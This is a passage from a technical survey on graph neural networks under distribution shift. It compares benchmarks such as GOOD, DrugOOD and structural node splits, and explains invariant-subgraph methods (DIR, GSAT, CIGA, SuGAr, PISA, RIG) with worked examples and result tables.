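On the HIV concept split by size, ERM's OOD score is 44.75 with ID validation and 63.26 with OOD validation. The training procedure is the same, and only the choice of which saved copy of the model to test differs. The standard deviation across ten runs is below 3 points in both cases, so random variation between runs does not explain the difference. A score of 44.75 is worse than guessing, as expected of a model that relies on size after the relation between size and activity has reversed. ID validation cannot detect this failure,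 as with the colour rule on the two-class digits. Choosing the copy by OOD validation also lowers the ID score from 88.05 to 82.97.

OOD validation improved ERM's OOD score on 31 of the 34 shifted splits, but often by less than a point. On the other three, it led to a worse model. For instance, the average error rose from 0.18 to 0.20 on a molecular solubility dataset split by scaffold.

Whether someone deploying a model would have an OOD validation set depends on the shift. A library that wants to classify next year's papers can hold back its most recent labelled year, and a chemist can hold back some scaffolds. The HIV concept split is much less realistic. Its OOD validation set has 9,956 labelled molecules, compared with 14,454 in the training set, and size relates to activity differently in the two sets. Anyone with that many extra labels would have good reason to train on most of them.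 This would also weaken the misleading relation between size and activity, because mixing data with different correlations makes each one less pronounced, as Gui and colleagues observe.

A deployer who does not know what shift is coming has no labelled examples of it, so 44.75 is the more relevant score for them. Unlabelled data might still help to estimate how well a model is doing, but *Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) called this a very young research topic. Gui and colleagues recommend validation data that contain the kinds of shift expected in use, which is sensible if the deployer can predict them.

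### Ten methods compared in 2022

GOOD compares ERM with nine other methods. Six are the general methods described earlier: IRM, VREx, GroupDRO, DANN, Deep CORAL and a version of Mixup adapted to graphs. The other three are specific to graphs. DIR looks for the part of a graph that determines its label, EERM creates artificial environments within a single network, and SRGNN pulls the training nodes' representations towards those of a less biased sample. DIR runs only on graph-level tasks, and EERM and SRGNN run only on node-level tasks.

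With OOD validation, GroupDRO had the best OOD score on 8 of the 34 shifted splits and VREx on 7. Mixup led on 6, all node-level, and DANN on 4. IRM and DIR led on 3 each and Deep CORAL on 1. Eight or nine methods competed on each split, so each would lead on about four by chance if all were equally good, which makes these counts less impressive.

Most of the leads were also tiny. On the digits concept split, GroupDRO led with 43.32, followed by VREx with 43.31 and ERM with 42.87, with a standard deviation across runs of about 0.7. On a set of molecular tests split by scaffold, VREx led with an average precision of 16.98, against 16.89 for ERM. Gui and colleagues concluded in 2022 that existing methods could improve generalisation, but not significantly. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) recounts a similar earlier finding on images in DomainBed, where carefully implemented ERM could equal or beat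 many specialised methods.

A few gains were too large to dismiss as noise, but they did not carry over from one kind of shift to another. On the HIV molecules split by size, DIR scored 72.61 under concept shift, more than 9 points above ERM, but 57.11 under covariate shift, almost 3 points below ERM. On a citation network split by degree, Mixup beat ERM by about 2 points on one split and 3 on the other. However, Mixup ran on a modified version of the GCN that the other methods used, so some of its advantage may come from the architecture.

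The benchmark's design may help explain why VREx did no better. VREx penalises variance in loss across training environments, so the penalty has little effect when the environments are alike. GOOD deliberately gives the environments in a concept split similar correlations. In Motif split by base, each small shape appears with one particular base in 99%, 97% or 95% of the graphs, depending on the environment. A rule that uses only the base therefore has losses of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. The variance of these losses is 0.00027, about a tenth of the 0.0025 for the colour rule on the two-class digits. VREx scored 81.56 on this split and ERM 81.44.

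### Drug discovery data

Molecular datasets pose a further problem, because they can contain thousands of environments with only a few molecules each. *DrugOOD* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides 96 datasets built from ChEMBL, a public database of the measured effects of small molecules on proteins and other biological targets. The task is to predict whether a molecule is active. The domains are the molecule's scaffold, its size and the assay, which is the experiment that produced the measurement. When the model also receives the target protein as an input, the protein and its family are domains too.

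On the datasets with the most reliable measurements, ERM's AUROC fell from ID to OOD test data by 17.64 points when the data were split by assay, 17.60 when split by scaffold and 24.87 when split by size. In the size split, the training set has the largest molecules, the OOD validation set has mid-sized ones and the OOD test set has the smallest. ERM scored 92.35 on the ID test set, 81.50 on the OOD validation set and 67.48 on the OOD test set. So even someone who validates a model on shifted data could badly overestimate its performance on molecules that are more unusual than those in the validation set.

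None of the five alternatives that Ji and colleagues tested clearly improved on ERM, and several did much worse. On the size split, IRM, Deep CORAL, GroupDRO and DANN scored between 57.00 and 63.45. One likely reason is that the environments are too small. The scaffold training set has 21,519 molecules and 6,881 scaffolds, or about three molecules per scaffold, and a loss averaged over three molecules is mostly noise. GOOD reduces this problem by grouping similar scaffolds or sizes into a single environment.

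Ji and colleagues also say that molecules of different sizes often have very different properties, which casts some doubt on GOOD's assumption that size is irrelevant to the label. Gui and colleagues class the shifts in DrugOOD as purely covariate, but this may not hold for the assay domain, because different assays often test different proteins. If the model does not know which protein an assay tests, the relation between a molecule's structure and its label can change from one assay to the next.

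### Splitting a network by its structure

Few networks come with dates or other information that would allow a meaningful split. Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, therefore split nodes by properties that can be computed from any network's links alone. They object that GOOD can properly create pure covariate or concept shifts only in synthetic data or by adding artificial features. They do not try to separate the two kinds of shift in their own splits.

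The first property is a node's importance, as measured by PageRank. Imagine a walker who follows random links and, with probability α at each step, jumps to a random node instead. A node's PageRank is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run. If π is the list of these shares, A the adjacency matrix, D the matrix with the nodes' degrees on its diagonal and p the probabilities of landing on each node after a jump, then

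π = (1 − α) A D⁻¹ π + α p

Training on nodes with high PageRank imitates a common bias in labelling, since people tend to label popular web pages or well-cited papers first.

Personalised PageRank uses the same formula as PageRank, but whenever the walker jumps, it returns to one chosen node. Nodes far from that node get low values even if they have many links. Training on the nodes with high values imitates data collection that starts at one point and spreads along links, as a web crawler does.

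The local clustering coefficient measures how densely a node's neighbours are linked to one another. For a node with d neighbours and γ links among them, it is

c = 2γ / (d(d − 1))

A node with only one neighbour gets a value of 0. In the earlier four-node graph, nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and node 4 is connected only to node 3. This graph shows how the value differs from PageRank.

| Node | PageRank with α = 0.2 | Clustering coefficient |
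|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0 |

Node 3 is the most important node, so a split by PageRank would put it in the training half. A split by clustering would put it in the test half with node 4, the least important. The same happens in large networks, where the low-clustering half contains both central and peripheral nodes.

Bazhenov and colleagues ranked the nodes of eight networks by each property and put the top half on the training side. They set aside a fifth of the other half as an OOD validation set and tested on the rest. They chose models without using any shifted data, which is stricter than choosing them by OOD validation, as GOOD does. Relative to its ID accuracy, ERM's accuracy fell by an average of 4.39% for PageRank, 13.56% for personalised PageRank and 5.52% for clustering. On the citation network CoraML, for example, accuracy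 under the PageRank split fell from 85.80% to 82.42%, which is a drop of 3.38 percentage points, or 3.94% in relative terms. The largest relative drop was 30.93%, on a network of photography products split by personalised PageRank.

The order of difficulty depends on the share of nodes on the training side of the split. Bazhenov and colleagues repeated the experiment with shares of 70% and 90%.

| Property | 50% on the training side | 70% | 90% |
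|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 4.39% | 3.28% | 6.36% |
| Personalised PageRank | 13.56% | 4.65% | 1.02% |
| Clustering coefficient | 5.52% | 6.17% | 10.60% |

When half of the nodes are used for training, the personalised PageRank split gives by far the largest loss, but at 90% it gives the smallest. At 90%, the training nodes come from almost every part of the network, so distance from the starting node hardly matters, while the clustering test set has shrunk to the nodes with the most extreme values. The personalised PageRank split also changes the class proportions more than the other two do, so its effect is not purely structural. Claiming that one kind of shift is harder than another therefore means little without also stating how far apart the training and test data are.

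### Accuracy and the detection of shifted nodes

Bazhenov and colleagues compared six training methods on seven of the networks: ERM, DANN, Deep CORAL, EERM, Mixup and deep ensembles, which combine several copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. The table gives each method's average rank by OOD accuracy, where 1 is best.

| Method | PageRank | Personalised PageRank | Clustering |
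|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Mixup | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| EERM | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| DANN | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Deep CORAL | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

Mixup and ensembles did best on average, and neither tries to learn invariant features. The more elaborate methods ranked close to ERM, with some exceptions. For example, on the citation network CiteSeer, split by personalised PageRank, EERM reached 61.95%, compared with 57.03% for ERM and 56.45% for Mixup. The comparison leaves out IRM, VREx and GroupDRO, so it does not test the two methods that led most often in GOOD.

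Bazhenov and colleagues also changed the network itself. They replaced one of the GNN's three message-passing layers with a layer that ignores the links, added shortcuts that carry a node's representation past each layer, and switched to a type of message passing that treats a node's own representation separately from its neighbours'. With ordinary training, the modified GNN had better OOD accuracy on five of the seven datasets for PageRank and clustering and on three for personalised PageRank. The gains on CoraML were small, between 0.1 and 2 points.

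These changes made it harder to detect that a node was unfamiliar. A model that classifies shifted nodes poorly may still be safe to use if it flags them for a person to check. A simple way to flag them is by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability across many classes. For the original GNN, a shifted node had higher entropy than an ID node 81% of the time under the PageRank split and 86% under personalised PageRank. Under the clustering split it was 52%, little better than guessing, possibly because standard GNNs cannot count the triangles that determine clustering.

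With the modified GNN, detection got worse on all seven datasets for PageRank and on six for personalised PageRank. For clustering, where detection had barely worked before, it improved on four and got worse on three. Bazhenov and colleagues see evidence that giving shifted nodes representations similar to those of familiar nodes helps a GNN classify them but stops it from telling the two apart. Invariant learning aims for this similarity, so a method that raises OOD accuracy could weaken a system that relies on flagging unusual cases. However, they tested only one set of architectural changes and did not measure how invariant methods affect detection.

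### Natural shifts and social groups

Most of these splits are artificial substitutes for natural shifts, which Bazhenov and colleagues acknowledge would be preferable where they are available. They find that their first split somewhat resembles splitting a citation network by date, since older papers have had longer to collect citations and so have higher PageRank. But a natural shift usually changes the features, links and labels together, and none of the designed splits reproduces the particular combination of changes that a deployed model will encounter.

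Natural shifts can lower performance more than the time split in GOOD suggests. Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *GraphLand*, collected datasets from industry and compared random splits with time splits of the same proportions. In one task, the model predicts the category of products sold by the clothing company H&M, using a network that links products often bought by the same customers. A GCN scored 73.38% on a random split and 56.91% when the test products were newer than the training products. It scored 47.05% when the newer products were also missing from the network during training, as they would be in practice. Always guessing the most common category gives about 19.5% under both kinds of split, so a change in how common that category is does not explain the fall. In another task, predicting how often users click on advertisements, the GCN did slightly better under the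 time split, explaining 37% of the variance compared with 35% under the random split.

GOOD, DrugOOD and the structural benchmark do not report separate OOD scores for each social group. GOOD's Twitch dataset comes closest, because it splits users of the streaming site by language. The task is to predict whether a user shows mature content. Under covariate shift, ERM's score fell from 70.66 to 48.95, but this is a single figure for all the test users, which can hide large differences between groups. For example, if 900 of 1,000 test users belong to one group and 100 to another, an overall accuracy of 80% could mean 80% for both groups, or 85% for the larger and 35% for the smaller.

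The 2026 benchmark from Guo and colleagues measures fairness separately from its tests under shift. Its main fairness measure is the difference in accuracy between nodes with many links and nodes with few. The benchmark reports results for demographic groups on only one dataset, a network of crowdworkers.

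## How do methods find the part of a graph that determines its label?

Invariant learning on whole graphs tries to base each prediction only on the invariant subgraph, such as the small group of atoms that makes a molecule dissolve in water. The training data include each graph's label but do not mark the part responsible for it, so a method has to find that part.

### Invariant and spurious parts

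Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, describe such graphs with a structural causal model, which writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. An invariant factor C produces one subgraph, a spurious factor S produces another, and together they make up the graph G. (C and S can also stand for the subgraphs themselves.) The environment E affects S but not C. The label Y depends on C, and S can relate to it in two ways:

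| Case | Label | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informative invariant features (FIIF) | Y = f(C) | S = g(C, E) |
| Partially informative invariant features (PIIF) | Y = f(C) | S = g(Y, E) |

Under FIIF, S adds no information about the label once C is known. Under PIIF, S depends on the label itself and can contain information about it that C lacks. This difference comes from the noise, which the equations leave out, because if C determined the label exactly, S could add nothing in either case.

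Suppose each graph attaches one of two small shapes, or motifs, to one of two larger bases. The motif sets the label, but random errors flip 25% of the labels. In 90% of the training graphs, the base matches the motif under FIIF and the final label under PIIF. The table gives the probability that a graph with motif 1 has label 1.

| Graph | FIIF | PIIF |
|---|---|---|
| Motif 1 with base 1 | 75% | 96% |
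| Motif 1 with base 0 | 75% | 25% |

Under FIIF, the base doesn't help predict the label once the motif is known, so the most accurate rule predicts from the motif and is right 75% of the time. Under PIIF, the base reveals many of the flipped labels, and a rule that predicts from the base is right 90% of the time until the environment changes. The two-class coloured digits are an example of PIIF because their colour depends on the label after flipping.

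*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset called Spurious-Motif that many later papers use. As in GOOD's Motif dataset, each of the 18,000 graphs joins a motif that determines the label (a cycle, a house or a crane) to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). In training, each motif appears on its matching base with probability b and on each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. With b = 0.9, for example, 90% of the houses have the same kind of base. The test graphs pair motifs and bases at random, and some have larger bases than any in training.

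Spurious-Motif is an example of FIIF without label noise. With b = 0.9, predicting the label from the base is wrong on 10% of the training graphs, while predicting it from the motif makes no errors. The objective of ordinary training (ERM) therefore favours the motif rule, and ERM fails only if training does not find that rule or the network cannot apply it to the test graphs. Under PIIF, ERM fails even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

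### From link scores to a prediction

Methods that select a subgraph usually use two GNNs. The first computes a representation z for every node and turns each pair of linked nodes into a score. In DIR, the method that Wu and colleagues proposed, the score of the link between u and v is

score(u, v) = σ(z(u) · z(v))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If z(u) = (1, 2) and z(v) = (2, 0.5), their product is 3 and the score is 0.95. If z(v) is (−2, 0.5) instead, the product is −1 and the score is 0.27. The model keeps the links with the highest scores, for example the top 40%, as its estimate of C. The remaining links are its estimate of S. The second GNN then predicts the label from the estimated C.

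This design does not prevent the model from selecting the base. Wu and colleagues tested four earlier methods that weight or select parts of a graph and train only to lower the average loss. With b = 0.9, they scored between 31.76% and 33.60% on the test graphs, about the same as guessing among three classes.

Keeping a fixed share of the links also causes problems when graphs vary in size. A house has six links. In a graph with 20 links, keeping 30% leaves six, exactly enough for the house. In a test graph with 60 links, the same rule keeps 18, so at least 12 come from outside the house, even if the scores are perfect.

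### Swapping the spurious part

DIR, short for discovering invariant rationales, creates artificial environments by swapping the estimated spurious parts between graphs. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Split every graph into an estimated C and an estimated S.
2. Pair each estimated C with estimated S parts from other graphs, and keep the label of the graph that C came from.
3. Predict the label from each pair, and compute the average loss R(s) for each swapped-in part s.
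4. Update the model to lower the mean of these losses plus λ times their variance.

The objective is therefore

mean of R(s) + λ · variance of R(s)

This penalty is the same as in VREx, but DIR treats each swapped-in part as an environment, so it needs no environment labels. In causal terms, the swap is an intervention on S, which Jiang and colleagues describe as replacing a variable's usual equation with a fixed value.

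DIR combines class scores from C and S instead of attaching the swapped part to the graph. One classifier scores the classes from C and another scores them from S. The model multiplies the C scores by weights between 0 and 1 computed from the S scores. The S classifier trains only on its own loss, which encourages it to learn the shortcut in place of the C classifier. At test time the model uses only the C classifier.

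Wu and colleagues compared DIR with ERM and three general methods. The dataset has no environment labels, so they had to train the three general methods on random groups. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | No correlation | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.99 | 39.69 | 38.93 | 33.61 |
| GroupDRO | 41.51 | 39.38 | 39.32 | 33.90 |
| VREx | 42.83 | 39.43 | 39.08 | 34.81 |
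| IRM | 42.26 | 41.30 | 40.16 | 35.12 |
| DIR without the variance penalty | 45.87 | 43.81 | 42.69 | 37.12 |
| DIR | 47.03 | 45.50 | 43.36 | 39.87 |

DIR beat ERM by 4 to 6 points, and more than half of the gain came from swapping alone. But with b = 0.9, on average only 19% of the five links it scored highest belonged to the motif. ERM scored only 42.99% even when motif and base were unrelated in training, so a misleading correlation cannot explain most of its errors. The larger test bases and the limits of the network probably explain much of the rest. DIR's gains on real data in 2022 were smaller. Accuracy on sentence sentiment rose from 81.44% to 83.29%, and AUROC on the HIV molecules rose from 76.20 to 77.05.

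DIR assumes FIIF, since it requires that S add no information about the label once C is known. Wu and colleagues proved that the true C satisfies DIR's objective, and that a model can recover C if the solution is unique. Chen and colleagues argue, however, that DIR has no guarantee under either FIIF or PIIF. One reason to doubt that the proof applies in practice is that the theory covers interventions on the true S, while training swaps the part the model currently identifies as S.

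Suppose the model mistakes the base for C. Its predictions from the selected part alone then depend only on the base, so the loss does not change when DIR swaps the motifs. The variance is zero, just as it is for a model that selects the motif, and only the mean loss can separate the two. On Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9, the mean loss favours the motif, which has an error of 0% against 10% for the base. In the PIIF example, the motif has an error of 25% and the base 10%, so DIR would favour the base.

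A bad early choice of links may also be hard to undo. Wu and colleagues found that DIR's selection of links changes little after the first stage of training, and that later training mainly improves the classifier.

### Limiting information with random masks

GSAT, or graph stochastic attention, limits how much information the selected part of the graph contains, instead of fixing the number of links to keep. Miao, Liu and Li (2022) take this approach in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* because the groups of atoms responsible for a property vary in size and may lie in separate parts of a molecule.

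The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if A and B are unrelated, and one bit if A settles a question with two equally likely answers. GSAT looks for a subgraph Ĉ that maximises

I(Ĉ; Y) − β · I(Ĉ; G)

The subgraph should contain as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the graph. This trade-off is called an information bottleneck.

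Neither term is easy to compute, so GSAT uses an approximation. A network gives every link a probability p of staying in the graph. In each training step, the model keeps or drops each link at random with that probability, then predicts the label from the links that remain. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus β times a cost for each link:

p · log(p / r) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − r))

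The penalty is zero when p equals a preset value r, which is 0.7 by default. It is 0.36 for a link that is always kept (p = 1) and 1.20 for one that is always dropped (p = 0). A link that does not help the prediction therefore moves towards p = 0.7, while a useful link can move to p = 1 if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. After training, the links with the highest p are the model's estimate of C. When Miao and colleagues replaced the random dropping with fixed weights, performance fell more than in any of their other tests.

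But with the default of 0.7, most of the base remains in any one training step. A tree that has lost 30% of its links may still be easy to tell from a wheel, so the masks weaken the shortcut but may not remove it.

Miao and colleagues proved that the true C maximises the bottleneck objective for any β between 0 and 1. Their proof assumes that any label noise is independent of the graph. This excludes PIIF, where S depends on the noisy label and so reveals part of the noise. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the graph information bottleneck works only under FIIF.

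Even under FIIF, the result does not always hold when labels are noisy. In the example with 25% of labels flipped, the motif contains 0.19 bits about the label, but identifying which of the two motifs is present takes 1 bit about the graph. With β = 0.5, selecting the motif scores 0.19 − 0.5 = −0.31, while selecting nothing scores 0, so β has to be smaller when labels are noisy. The last step of the proof assumes that the label determines C exactly, which is true only without noise.

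In the main comparison on Spurious-Motif, which used the same network as Wu and colleagues, GSAT scored 53.27%, 56.50% and 53.11% for b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. DIR had scored 45.50%, 43.36% and 39.87%. Miao and colleagues also tried GIN, a network that sums over neighbours, and PNA, which combines several kinds of aggregation.

| Network and training | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, ordinary | 39.87 | 39.04 | 38.57 |
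| GIN, GSAT | 52.74 | 49.12 | 44.22 |
| PNA, ordinary | 68.15 | 66.35 | 61.40 |
| PNA, GSAT | 68.74 | 64.38 | 57.01 |

Changing the network helped far more than changing the training method. PNA with ordinary training beat GIN with GSAT by at least 15 points in every column, which fits the suspicion that many errors on this dataset come from networks that fail to recognise the motif. On PNA, GSAT also lowered accuracy for b = 0.7 and 0.9. (A version that started from an already trained PNA avoided this loss but gained at most 1.6 points.)

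GSAT had mostly picked the right links. With PNA and b = 0.9, it scored a motif link higher than a link outside the motif 89% of the time. Highlighting the right part of a graph therefore does not ensure that the classifier uses it well.

### Matching graphs that share a label

CIGA, the method of Chen and colleagues, compares the subgraphs that it selects from different graphs. If two graphs have the same label but come from different environments, their invariant parts should be alike and their spurious parts may differ. CIGA therefore rewards the model for selecting similar subgraphs from graphs with the same label. For each graph it takes one other graph with the same label and several with different labels, measures how similar the selected subgraphs' representations are, and minimises

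−log( e^(similarity to same label) / (e^(similarity to same label) + sum of e^(similarity to each different label)) )

Suppose two graphs with different labels both have similarity 0. The loss is 0.24 if the graph with the same label has similarity 2, and 1.10 if it also has similarity 0.

On Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9, two training graphs with the same label always have the same motif, but have the same base only 81.5% of the time. Selecting the motif therefore gives a lower loss than selecting the base. Selecting both also gives high similarity whenever the bases match, so CIGA needs a way to exclude the base.

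The first version, CIGAv1, limits the size of the selected subgraph. Chen and colleagues proved that this works if every invariant subgraph has the same known size. If the limit is too high, the model can also select parts of S, and without any limit it can select the whole graph.

The second version, CIGAv2, also trains a classifier on the links left over. If a piece of the base is in the selected part, the leftover part contains less information about the label, so rewarding accurate predictions from the leftovers pushes the base out. To stop the motif from moving out as well, CIGAv2 requires the leftover part to be no more informative than the selected part:

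maximise I(Ĉ; Y) + I(Ŝ; Y), subject to I(Ŝ; Y) ≤ I(Ĉ; Y)

Here Ĉ is the selected part of the graph and Ŝ is the leftover part. The requirement that same-label graphs yield similar subgraphs still applies. In practice, CIGAv2 adds the leftover classifier's loss only for graphs where it is at least as high as the main classifier's loss.

In theory, CIGAv2 does not need to know the size of C. In the experiments, however, Chen and colleagues gave all the subgraph methods the same preset selection ratio, so varying graph sizes are still partly a problem.

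They tested both versions in 2022 on Spurious-Motif and on a harder variant in which node features also correlate with the label. The last row shows ERM on randomly shuffled data, which has no distribution shift.

| Method | Base only: b = 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Base and features: b = 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.49 | 55.48 | 49.64 | 58.18 | 49.29 | 41.36 |
| CIGAv1 | 71.07 | 63.23 | 51.78 | 74.35 | 64.54 | 49.01 |
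| CIGAv2 | 77.33 | 69.29 | 63.41 | 72.42 | 70.83 | 54.25 |
| ERM, no shift | 88.70 | 88.70 | 88.70 | 88.73 | 88.73 | 88.73 |

CIGAv2 beat ERM by 13 to 22 points, and its advantage over CIGAv1 was largest in the first task with b = 0.9. ERM scored 49.64% there but 33.61% in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, also with b = 0.9. The networks and other details differ, so we can't tell which method is better by comparing scores from separate papers.

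The improvement was much smaller on drug data. On three DrugOOD datasets, split by assay, scaffold and size, CIGAv2 raised AUROC by 1.4, 0.9 and 1.1 points. Shuffling the data to remove the shift raised AUROC by 14 to 19 points, so CIGAv2 recovered at most about a tenth of the AUROC lost to the shift.

CIGA did somewhat better on four biological datasets with larger test graphs. Chen and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and true labels, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. CIGAv1 averaged 0.29 and CIGAv2 0.27, compared with 0.20 for ERM and 0.25 for the best of the density-based models that Bevilacqua and colleagues designed for such shifts.

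CIGA's guarantee covers both FIIF and PIIF, but only if C varies no more than S among graphs with the same label. This assumption is false in the earlier PIIF example, where two graphs with the same label share a motif 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) and a base 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Rewarding similarity between such graphs leads the model to select the base. So CIGA can handle PIIF only when the invariant part predicts the label at least as reliably as the spurious part.

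The two-class coloured digits violate the assumption because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. Chen and colleagues converted these digits into graphs and obtained 44.91% accuracy with CIGAv2 and 13.96% with ERM. CIGAv2 is a large improvement over ERM, but both are below the 50% expected from guessing.

### More than one invariant subgraph

DIR and CIGA are designed to find one invariant part, but a label can depend on several. Aspirin's activity, for example, depends on two groups of atoms, a carboxyl group and an ester group. In *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a model that finds only one of these parts is likely to fill the rest of its selection with spurious links. Their method, SuGAr (AAAI 2025), trains ten CIGA-style models in parallel and combines the results.

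Using several models helps only if they differ. SuGAr gives each model a version of the graph with some links randomly removed, and adds a penalty when two models give high scores to the same links. For each pair of models, the penalty is the sum over all links of the product of their two scores.

Liu and colleagues' model can combine the scores by taking either the average or the maximum for each link, and it then keeps the top links. The choice matters, for example, in a made-up case where two models have each found one of two motifs.

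| Links | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First motif | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Second motif | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Base | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Averaging ranks the base first, although neither model ranked it highest. Taking the maximum ranks both motifs first, but it would also keep any spurious link that a single model scored highly. After the selection, all ten classifiers predict the label from the combined subgraph, and SuGAr averages their probabilities. A faster version averages the weights of the ten networks into one network, which takes no longer to run than a single model. This version adds networks to the average one at a time and keeps only those that improve validation accuracy.

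*PISA* (Ghasemi, Wani and colleagues, 2025) trains its models as SuGAr does but combines their predictions differently. It freezes the trained models, then trains a small network to turn their predictions into a final one. This network can weight the models differently for different graphs. It worked best with three or four layers and became less accurate with more.

The table compares these methods on Spurious-Motif, on a version with two motifs per graph, and on nine other datasets: six from DrugOOD, two for sentence sentiment, and the coloured digits. The last column averages AUROC for the drug datasets and accuracy for the others.

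| Method | One motif, b = 0.9 | Two motifs, b = 0.9 | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.89 | 40.34 | 59.90 |
| CIGA | 53.20 | 48.28 | 60.17 |
| Ten CIGA models voting | 61.25 | 54.84 | 62.42 |
| SuGAr, averaged weights | 81.61 | 75.87 | 63.66 |
| SuGAr, voting | 84.80 | 77.71 | 65.41 |
| PISA | 84.02 | 78.15 | 65.40 |

SuGAr beat CIGA by 32 points on the original dataset, which has one invariant motif, and by 29 points on the version with two. Finding several invariant subgraphs therefore cannot be the only reason for its success. Training on randomly thinned graphs and combining the scores may also correct the mistakes of individual models. In most tests by Liu and colleagues, the random thinning helped more than the penalty on similar scores.

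The average for the nine datasets depends heavily on the coloured digits, where SuGAr scored 28.63% and ten voting CIGA models scored 11.84%. This gap accounts for more than half of the difference between their averages. SuGAr's standard deviation on this dataset was almost 18 points, and its score is far below the 50% expected from guessing. On the DrugOOD datasets, SuGAr beat the ten voting models by 0.4 to 2.1 points.

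Ghasemi and colleagues report that PISA improves on earlier methods by up to 5%. But almost all the scores they give for SuGAr are for the version with averaged weights. SuGAr's voting version has about the same average score as PISA on the nine datasets and a slightly higher average on the synthetic graphs, about 84% compared with 83.4%.

Neither SuGAr nor PISA removes CIGA's weaknesses. SuGAr's theory still assumes that all invariant subgraphs have the same known size. PISA's final network trains with an ordinary classification loss, so if one of the models relies on a base that matches the label in 90% of the training graphs, the network can lower its loss by relying on that model.

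### Information shared by both parts

In *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (December 2025), Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta argued that CIGAv2 measures information too coarsely. They divide the information that C and S contain about the label into four parts: what only C provides, what only S provides, what both provide (the redundant information), and what a model can learn only from the two together. The table applies this division to the earlier example with noisy labels.

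| Bits of information about the label | FIIF | PIIF |
|---|---|---|
| In the motif | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| In the base | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| In both (redundant) | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| In the base only | 0 | 0.34 |

Under FIIF, the motif contains everything that the base reveals about the label. CIGAv2 rewards any information about the label in the leftover part, even if the selected part lacks it, so the model can improve its objective by moving pieces of the motif into the leftover part. Under PIIF, the base can be more informative than the motif, as it is here. The correct split then violates CIGAv2's requirement that the leftover part be no more informative than the selected part, and the model can meet that requirement only by selecting some of the base.

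Their method, RIG, drops this requirement and rewards only the redundant information:

maximise I(Ĉ; Y) + redundant information in Ĉ and Ŝ about Y

After a warm-up with ordinary training, RIG alternates between two steps:

1. It freezes the link scores and trains two encoders, one for each part, to give matching outputs from which a classifier can predict the label. Whatever the outputs have in common is an estimate of the redundant information.
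2. It freezes those encoders and updates the link scores and the main classifier. The loss combines the errors of the predictions from both parts with a term that compares the selected subgraphs across graphs.

The objective alone does not solve PIIF. With the numbers in the table, the correct split scores 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. Selecting the base and leaving the motif scores 0.53 + 0.19 = 0.72, so maximising the objective would produce the wrong split.

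The comparison between graphs has to rule this out. RIG takes its comparison from GALA, a 2023 method that first trains an assistant model with ERM. The assistant tends to rely on the base, so graphs that it labels correctly usually have the most common base for their label, and graphs that it labels wrongly usually have a different one. The method then pairs graphs with the same label, one from each group, and these pairs often share a motif but not a base. Rewarding the selection of similar parts from both graphs therefore favours the motif, even if the base is the better predictor overall. This works only if the assistant relies on the spurious part.

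Halder and colleagues tested RIG on synthetic graphs in which the invariant and spurious parts each match the label with a set probability. The table gives accuracy, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets for GALA and RIG.

| Invariant / spurious match | ERM | CIGAv2 | GALA | RIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.6 | 77.36 | 74.41 | 83.25 (0.88) | 83.03 (0.58) |
| 0.8 / 0.7 | 74.64 | 70.67 | 81.43 (0.59) | 82.05 (1.36) |
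| 0.8 / 0.9 | 50.77 | 49.24 | 76.51 (1.93) | 77.82 (1.78) |
| 0.7 / 0.9 | 42.09 | 38.57 | 64.44 (4.83) | 65.56 (4.49) |

When the spurious part is the better predictor, as in the last two rows, CIGAv2 does no better than ERM, which fits the argument against it. RIG beats ERM by more than 23 points in both rows, but GALA achieves almost all of this gain. Redundant information adds another 1.1 to 1.3 points, which is less than one standard deviation.

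Results on the real datasets are similar. On the coloured digits, RIG scored 69.00%, GALA 68.95% and CIGAv2 22.56%. RIG had the best average on five of the six DrugOOD datasets, but its largest lead over the best earlier method was 1.1 points, on a scaffold split where the standard deviations were about 1 point.

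## How does invariant learning work for nodes in a single network?

Methods for whole graphs can compare thousands of separate samples, but a node-level task often provides only one network for training and usually no labels that assign its nodes to environments. Invariant learning on nodes therefore has to define what counts as a sample and where the environments come from.

### A network as a set of neighbourhoods

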